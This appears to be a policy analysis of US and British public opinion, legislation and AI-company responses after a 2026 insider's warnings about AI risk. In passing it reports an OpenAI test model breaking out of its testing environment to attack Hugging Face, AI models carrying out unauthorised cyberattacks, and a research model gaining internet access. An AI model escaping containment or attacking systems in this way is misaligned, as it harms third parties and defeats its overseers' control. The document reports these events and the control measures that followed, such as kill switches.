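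The July figure predates the September warnings, so it cannot show whether they made AI more salient. Later polls suggest that AI did not displace voters' usual priorities. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years and had just grown in importance. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities just before the midterm elections. AI may still have moved up among lower-ranked issues.

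This is hard to reconcile with the 17% who told Public First that it was almost certain AI could destroy humanity. That is a larger share than named immigration or inflation to Gallup in July. Some may have chosen the strongest answer without thinking much about it. Others may believe it but see no point in asking a government for help. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, compared AI to the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

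The Seismic Foundation has found that people rank extinction lowest even among their worries about AI. The foundation also helped to produce the message test in which existential risk came last of six themes. A YouGov survey from before September 2026, which did not make people choose between concerns, found a similar pattern. In it, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

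People can still worry about a risk that ranks low, and its rank depends on what else is on the list. When Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI in October 2025, the possible suffering of AI systems came clearly last. People also weigh extinction against problems they already have. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans had said that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs.

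Other countries have similar priorities. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked adults in 107 countries and areas about their country's most pressing problem. The economy, work, governance and safety ranked highest, and people's daily experience influenced their answers more than outside indicators did.

### Comparisons with earlier polls

The fairest way to measure September's effect is to compare answers to the same question before and after, which Quinnipiac's polls allow for one question. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the opposite. The university described this as little changed since March. A summer of incidents with AI agents and a week of warnings on the evening news had hardly altered what people expected AI to do to their own lives. Their views on extinction may have changed anyway,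 because a person can find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what later systems will do. Quinnipiac did not report an earlier figure for its question on human survival.

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts the share who thought so in February at 63%. A YouGov poll found 71% in May, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the AP-NORC figure for late September as 64%.

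The comparison with Pew may even make September's figure look too high, because 16% in Pew's poll were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like everyone else, its figure would have been 63 ÷ 84, or 75%. They might not have divided that way, but most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the warnings, and these polls give no sign that the warnings increased that share.

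Something similar happened in 2023, when the most famous campaigns did not leave more people worried by the end of the year. Less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. By 20 November, after the 22-word statement, *Time*'s cover and the Bletchley summit, the figure was 43%, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The share who were not at all concerned had risen from 17% to 23%. Concern might have fallen further without the warnings.

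YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests a change in British opinion. It appeared in the same week as the September warnings, but the trend may have begun long before then, and worries about AI's impact can concern jobs and schools as well as extinction. To separate the effect of Coxon's posts from everything else, a pollster would need to have questioned the same people just before 8 September and again soon afterwards.

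### The growing gap between the parties

The clearest change is that liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives are about as worried as before. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

It is unclear how much of this happened in September. Before then, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. If liberals resemble Democrats, their 61% might reflect a sudden jump, but it might also reflect the question's wording. Naming AI makes the danger easier to picture, so people may report more concern about AI than about technology in general, even though AI is a technology.

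Other polls suggest that the gap was small until the summer. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern in Clearer Thinking's 2025 study. The gap was still small in Annenberg's survey in early 2026 and in YouGov's late-May poll (2026). It was much larger in late September, in the AP-NORC poll and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

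| Date in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Negative rating of AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
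| 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Only the two questions about speed are similar enough to compare. The gap on these grew from 5 points to 22, mostly because the Republican figure fell by 12. The pollsters and samples differed, so the true change may be smaller, but the measured change is too large to dismiss. The most likely cause is President Trump's rejection of the warnings in mid-September. Public First's gap may be smaller because it interviewed people while that news was breaking. It also counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, whereas YouGov counted only those who called the risks very serious.

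The warnings therefore seem to have divided Americans more than they alarmed them. By the end of September, AI met all three conditions that Allaham and colleagues set for a politicised issue, including polarised positions.

Voters were still far from fully divided by party. According to Landymore, Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, and slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause development (44%) than to continue it (40%). Most Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly after Trump said he had no concerns about it. Nationally, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, but Democrats gained little from this. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party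 was better on the issue.

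## What governments and companies did after September 2026

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of 8 September 2026, the Senate's main attempt to pass an AI safety law had stalled. It predated the posts, as did several of the other bills that politicians promoted that month. The warnings could still have changed how many votes these bills had, how strict they were, or how soon they came to a vote.

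### Bills and lobbying before the resignation

Senate work on an AI bill was well advanced before Coxon's posts, so the posts cannot have started it. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had steered an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Their 2026 proposal built on it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had planned a markup, a meeting to amend and vote on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it to concentrate on child safety, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Early on 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's posts, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following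 week.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, pass independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the duties depend on a developer's size and research spending, so start-ups would be exempt from most of them.

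Both versions included preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the June draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented the July bill as a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 covers many of the same subjects, so it would be an obvious candidate for preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

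The press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office quotes a supporter who cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", almost certainly a reference to the Hugging Face incident. The incident gave the sponsors an argument for the bill on the day they introduced it, but it cannot have prompted the bill, because their draft had come out the month before.

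Campaigners had been lobbying Congress all this time. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Its British supporters had sent about 10,000 emails. The American briefings are harder to assess than the British ones, because the figure combines legislators with their staff and ControlAI's summary doesn't include the number of members it persuaded. ControlAI refuses to back measures that leave the danger of extinction in place, such as moratoriums on data centres. By that standard, neither the House bill nor the Senate proposal was what it wanted.

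### The Senate proposal

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar led the Senate talks. They published no text, so the public knew their proposal mainly from aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, gave the outline on 11 September. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added details three days later. The proposal covered only the most advanced models, and would have worked roughly like this:

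1. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
2. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking such steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
3. If the government judged a model unsafe, it could block the release.
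4. The company could challenge that decision in federal court.

Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". A duty of care works best when people know which precautions prevent the harm, as with a guard on a saw. Evan Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. If no adequate precaution exists, a court could decide either that a company has done enough by following the industry's usual practice or that it should not have built the system at all, so the negotiators would have had to write down which they meant.

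The power to block releases also has a gap, because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI was still testing its model when the model attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on release would have come too late. A duty of care might cover conduct inside a laboratory, and government auditors might notice weak containment.

Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He did not mention loss of control, the danger that most worries campaigners. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, so depending on the final text, Congress could have overridden SB 53's provisions on loss of control without replacing them.

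### Twenty organisations write to the Senate

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, says advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They called for the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards, and for mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models, including before companies use them internally. They also wanted federal law to set only minimum requirements, so that states could still pass stricter laws.

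They did not ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, although Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo signed. Leaving these out probably helped attract a wide coalition. The Future of Life Institute and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety signed alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. People who worry about extinction and people who work on present harms have often campaigned separately, but here they asked for the same law. This is some evidence against the distraction objection, at least among lobbyists.

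The letter is also unusually direct evidence about motives, because its signatories gave two reasons for acting: the summer's incidents with AI agents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Warnings from insiders therefore affected how these groups argued but didn't create their demands, since ARI had already opposed the House bill's preemption clause in July.

### Why the talks stalled

Gold had reported momentum on 10 September, but by 16 September Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone. On 29 September they wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill, and that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between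 an election and the start of the new Congress. He called this frustrating.

The parties disagreed about who should test the models and how far federal law should override state law. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. She had commented on the proposal but was not one of the negotiators. Republicans wanted the industry closely involved. Senator Thom Tillis, who rejected President Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", still thought the companies should first work out how to regulate themselves.

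Congress also had little time, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November election and the Senate for three. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said on 15 September that he did not see a solution reaching a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation had hardly come up at their party's policy lunch that day.

Trump's opposition made the effort harder to justify. He said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute AI companies, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, considered the fear of extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He rejected a moratorium, saying that America would lose its lead over China. A senator who compromised on preemption in September would have angered allies for a bill the president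 would probably veto. Democrats who expected to win the midterms may also have preferred to wait for better terms, though none of the negotiators said so.

Other proposals competed for attention. The table shows those that Roll Call and Stanciuc (2026) described in mid-September in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

| Main sponsors | What they proposed |
|---|---|
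| Obernolte and Trahan | Safety frameworks and independent audits for large developers, with state laws on AI development overridden for three years |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A mandatory "kill switch", and power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |
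| John Kennedy (Republican) | A separate kill switch bill |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | A ban on superintelligence |

Lieu's support for a kill switch, listed in the table, is a change from his caution in 2024. The Hugging Face incident may not be what first persuaded him, but a specific threat was no longer hard to name after it.

Solender (2026) headlined a story about Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Demanding a vote is not panic, and Congress did not rush through a careless law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made a better criticism in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asking why politicians did not simply use existing laws. Trump also said existing powers were sufficient. But the president can decide not to use those powers, and campaigners wanted duties that would bind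 companies whoever was in office.

### The midterms and the next Congress

Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks in early October, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A month later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

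*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Campaigners have reason to be careful with that figure because the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one who feared extinction. The question also prompted people by naming AI, which Gallup's open question does not do.

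The new majority's plans reflect the same mix of concerns. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Schumer wanted to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Trahan planned two bills, one to have independent experts evaluate leading models and one to clarify when companies are liable for what their systems do. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath. Control of the committees lets Democrats demand such testimony without the president's consent.

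A Senate leadership contest pushed AI safety further up the agenda. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, listing AI safety as one of three priorities for the Democratic Party, with affordability and accountability (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a special Senate committee on AI and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a wider debate among Democrats about how to set rules quickly.

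Van Hollen replied within days, promising mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The evaluation promise resembles the September letter's demand for mandatory, independent audits, but the FRONTIER Act had contained independent audits since July, so the resemblance does not prove that the coalition persuaded him. He was willing to compete for votes on the issue, which suggests that AI safety had become important to Democratic senators, though not necessarily to voters.

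Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so even with 56 seats the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators. They could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year, which the president would find harder to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a law was much more likely than people expected, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

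Some Republicans may cooperate. Moran joined the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer in launching a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides opposed both doing nothing and a total ban on AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, suggested a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, expected little from these efforts because, he argued, technology companies fund politicians and help write the laws meant to restrain the companies.

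Newsweek's December preview said the existing bills were still in committee. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) began its account of the Democrats' plans with AI models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The incidents were still part of the political argument three months after Coxon's week on the evening news.

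### California and Britain

California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, less than a day after Coxon posted his warning on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. The state's legislature finishes its regular session at the end of August in election years, so both houses had already passed the bill. At most, the warning added urgency to the governor's existing plan to sign it.

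Earlier campaigns have a stronger claim to some of the credit. The campaigners' 2024 bill, SB 1047, had included outside audits, so the idea was already familiar in Sacramento. The Hugging Face incident could also have won votes in August. Dividing the credit would require knowing who drafted the new bill and what legislators said about it before July.

The same caution applies in Britain, where Alex Sobel had announced his superintelligence bill before Coxon's posts. In October, the government proposed powers over foreign AI companies, but these address attacks by AI agents much more directly than they address Coxon's forecast.

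### Slowdown calls, share prices and a lawsuit

The heads of several of the largest AI companies called for slower development in the week after the posts. AI shares fell worldwide on Monday 14 September, and Reuters linked the fall to these calls. It is doubtful that investors panicked. They had known about Coxon's forecast since the previous week, but the executives' calls were new information about future sales, and selling shares on that information can be rational.

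Technology shares fell sharply again on 5 November, two days after the midterms. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, but also that the enormous spending on AI would not pay off, so the fall is a poor measure of how likely they thought a law to slow AI development was.

Two critics, Wimbish and Dayen, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, but if all its rivals slow down too, it can save money without falling behind. Having a financial reason to want a slowdown does not show that the companies' safety concerns are false.

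A joint slowdown also raises a legal problem, because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they accused the companies of making an illegal agreement through their leaders' public support for slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The lawsuit gives executives a reason to say less in public about slowing down, even if the subscribers lose. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

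Newsweek later reported that Amodei would accept a full pause if it were verifiable, "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Until then he wanted democracies to regulate how quickly their own companies developed AI, restrict chip exports and improve security at AI laboratories, so that China could not catch up. This position is more specific than a general call to slow down, but it also means that Anthropic will keep developing more capable models unless governments act.

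### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's pauses

The companies also took steps that did not depend on Congress. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR and three other organisations. It kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication.

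Publicity may have encouraged both companies, since critics had accused them of hiding what happened inside. However, the coalition's letter of 16 September already mentions "recent voluntary commitments to transparency" by leading laboratories, so the move towards openness had begun earlier. The signatories also pointed out the weakness of such arrangements, which extend only as far as the companies allow.

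An incident at OpenAI explains its September pause better than the publicity around Coxon's warning does. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Coxon's warning was still in the news, and the scrutiny may have made OpenAI readier to stop. But OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, three weeks before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

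The pause was also much narrower than the one campaigners had requested in 2023. It covered one company for 11 days, whereas they had asked every laboratory to pause for six months. OpenAI used the pause to fix a particular failure, and afterwards ran its most advanced training without a live internet connection. It also set up a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
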